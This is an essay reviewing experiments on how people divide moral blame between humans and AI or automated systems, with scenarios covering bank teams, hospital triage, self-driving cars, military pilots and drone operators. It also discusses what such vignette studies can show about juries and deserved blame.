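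Participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.81 points on average, and those with a human colleague gave themselves 40.81. The researchers had expected this, even though people tend to blame algorithms for errors and to protect themselves. Three more studies, which brought the total to 1,801 participants, found the same pattern with somewhat larger differences.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. An AI works within limits that other people set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In their second study, 602 people judged a bank employee, giving the employee about 65 points if the teammate was an AI and just over 50 if it was a person. Whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misnumbered some files made no significant difference. Participants thought the employee had more freedom to act than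 an AI teammate, and this belief accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect.

The researchers tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they claim responsibility to feel important. But participants with an AI teammate felt no more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse an AI because it seems to lack a mind. Participants did rate the AI as less able to plan or to tell right from wrong, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

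Perceived autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit the responsibility they had already assigned.

A bigger problem is that the slider gives the human every point a participant takes from the AI, so the results can't show whether participants blame themselves more or blame the AI less than they would a colleague. In the first study, people with an AI teammate still put slightly more than half the responsibility on the AI. They could not blame the bank or the software's supplier. Nyilasy and colleagues say the sensible answer was an even split, but someone who thinks software can't be morally responsible would reasonably give the human all 100 points.

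### A nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board

A project presented at a 2026 conference in Utrecht let participants assign blame among more candidates. The researchers announced results from 3,700 participants across several scenarios. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two of the experiments, with 780 participants. In the scenario, an AI triage system called Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies as a result. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

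In the first experiment, the nurse either had to authorise every decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Participants rated everyone about the same in the first two arrangements, which lawyers and regulators often distinguish sharply. The ratings of the three human parties changed only when the system ran alone, and the nurse's changed most. People apparently care much more about whether a person could have intervened than about whether the system needed that person's approval.

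The second experiment varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings of the nurse, the person closest to the patient, hardly changed.

In the invented hospital, Ben would get more blame without Anna getting any less. Whether this is unfair depends on the failure. If the design hid something the nurse needed to know, she had less practical control and deserves less blame. If she could easily have noticed the problem, she is still at fault even though the designers are too.

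### Two drivers and one pedestrian

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on shared blame. Data collection began in 2017, before the crash in Tempe. In the vignettes, a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who is supposed to correct the first one's errors, and either can be a human or a machine.

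When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to intervene, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies, and it arose because participants were more lenient towards machines with a human partner. In the first study, a machine driving under human supervision got 57 points of blame, while one driving under another machine's supervision got 68 for the same behaviour.

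The gap shrank as the experiments became more realistic. It was about 11 points when participants read mock newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles. The smaller gap is still statistically significant, but it is weak support for the paper's warning that juries would let carmakers off too lightly.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) later found no such gap. Its three studies, with 628 people in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Awad and colleagues' stories instead had one driver supervising the other, but this seems unlikely to explain the different result, because their participants blamed the human more in either role. Perhaps the true gap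 is small. If it is near 2.6 points, studies with 628 participants could easily miss it.

### The general and the AI pilot

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a vignette based on Sparrow's thought experiment. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2.

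Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and held General Smith more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. The average responsibility rating for pilot and general together didn't differ significantly between the versions. The higher ratings for Smith in the AI version contradict Kneer and Christen's remark that people "partly exculpate" those higher in the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system.

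Sparrow expected people to resist calling a machine morally responsible, but these participants rated the AI pilot above the middle of the scale overall. This result refutes his prediction about what people think, but not his argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible.

### Why the results differ

In other experiments, participants act as the operator. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI ruled out unsafe responses, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, even though they could have rejected it. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. In the earlier emergencies, though, people with one option made better and faster decisions.

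Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, found that military cadets similarly reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI. The cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Whom participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human or AI teammate | Themselves or another employee | Larger share for the human with an AI teammate |
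| Kneer and Christen | Human or AI pilot | The general | More responsible for sending the AI |
| Awad and colleagues | Which driver was human | Human driver, car or carmaker | Human blamed more when both erred |
| *In the loop, out of sync* | Adequate or inadequate design | Nurse, IT staff and board | More for IT staff and board, no change for the nurse |
| Faas and colleagues | One option or several | Themselves | Less responsible with one |
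| Salatino and colleagues | Help from an AI | Themselves | Less responsible with an AI |

The bank employees took more responsibility when they worked with an AI, while the cadets took less. Whether people judge themselves or others doesn't explain this conflict. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, participants gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one, and gave an employee called Jo 64 and 55. People were easier on themselves than on Jo, but having an AI teammate raised both scores by about the same amount.

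The results more likely differ because the studies made different comparisons. The bank study compared working with an AI teammate to working with a human one, whereas the cadet study compared working with an AI to deciding alone. Any partner lets people share responsibility, and a human partner may take a larger share than an AI. People could therefore feel fully responsible when deciding alone, less responsible with an AI, and least responsible with a human colleague.

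Motives may also matter. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who let an AI take part in a decision about sharing money gave significantly less to the other person. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Unlike the imaginary bank employees, the participants in this study had something to gain by passing on responsibility.

Who acts last makes little difference to who gets blamed. The second driver got slightly less blame than the first in some of Awad and colleagues' studies and slightly more in another, with no clear difference in the national sample. The Utrecht participants didn't distinguish between a nurse who had to approve each decision and one who could only step in.

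People don't necessarily blame the humans around an AI less when it seems more sophisticated. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) described the same accidents to participants as involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". Participants blamed the robot slightly more than the machine, but blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both versions. Similarly, when a military robot killed a civilian, a more sophisticated robot got more blame, but the people responsible for operating it safely got no less. The remaining humans seem to get more blame when an AI replaces a person, but about the same amount when a sophisticated machine replaces a simple one.

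### What vignettes can predict

Vignette studies are a limited guide to how juries decide. Like the mock jurors who judged radiologists, these participants heard no witnesses and didn't deliberate. Converted into shares of fault, the national sample's ratings would assign about 51% to a human supervising a self-driving car. The Florida jury assigned George McGee 67%, but McGee had been reaching for his phone, and the jurors heard evidence at trial about what he and Tesla had done. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, so a manufacturer can owe a large sum even when jurors put most of the blame on the driver.

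These experiments are better evidence of public opinion, at least when the sample is representative. The Americans in the national sample blamed the machine's side almost as much as they blamed the human, which gives little support to the idea that prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez because the public sees only the human's mistake.

However, small changes in wording can affect people's answers. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment that compared "Dr. AI advised" with "The AI system was used to advise". The wording changed whom people held responsible, especially among those with little experience of such systems. Calling an AI a teammate in a vignette may therefore influence whom participants hold responsible.

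An experiment in which people do the task is more informative about operators' sense of duty than one in which they imagine it, but a simulated drone crash still has no victims. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which deals with civilian harm by military teams, proposes interviewing real operators about how responsible they felt for a decision and what affected that feeling. Its author, Kate Devitt, suggests that operators who defer to automation may feel less responsible. If so, their sense of duty would be weakest when they most need to check the machine. This may have been true of the triage professionals who felt less responsible for patients the agent handled alone.

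How responsible operators feel may also be a poor guide to how much others will blame them. The drone supervisors with one option felt less responsible, while the Utrecht participants blamed a nurse who could intervene, no matter how well the system was designed. Someone whose job is to approve a single suggestion may therefore get more blame than they expect and become a moral crumple zone. None of these experiments asked operators and outsiders about the same failure, which would test this.

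### Why perceived blame doesn't settle deserved blame

A survey can't establish who ought to be blamed, even if everyone agrees. Participants' answers change when the same advice is described with a different phrase, though the phrasing shouldn't affect what anyone deserves. Most philosophers would also call it a mistake to hold EMEX2 morally responsible. If participants were wrong about the pilot, their agreement about the general doesn't prove that he was guilty.

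The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody is a suitable target. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) argues that this desire can't justify punishment when there is no clear candidate for blame. That seems right, because people would want someone to answer for the dead soldiers just as strongly if General Smith had taken every reasonable precaution.

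Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect them to foresee the consequences of using one, not because they think the occupants have more control. Foresight is a good reason to blame someone who ignores a known defect, but a poor reason to blame an ordinary passenger in a licensed driverless taxi, who knows far less about the software than the company or the regulator.

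Perceived blame still matters to anyone who writes the rules because, the Utrecht researchers argue, people are less likely to accept and obey rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. That is a reason to explain an unpopular rule, but not to punish the nurse because the public expects it. After a death like the one in the vignette, the hospital could publish what the nurse's screen showed and how long she had to read it, so that people can judge her on what she could have known.
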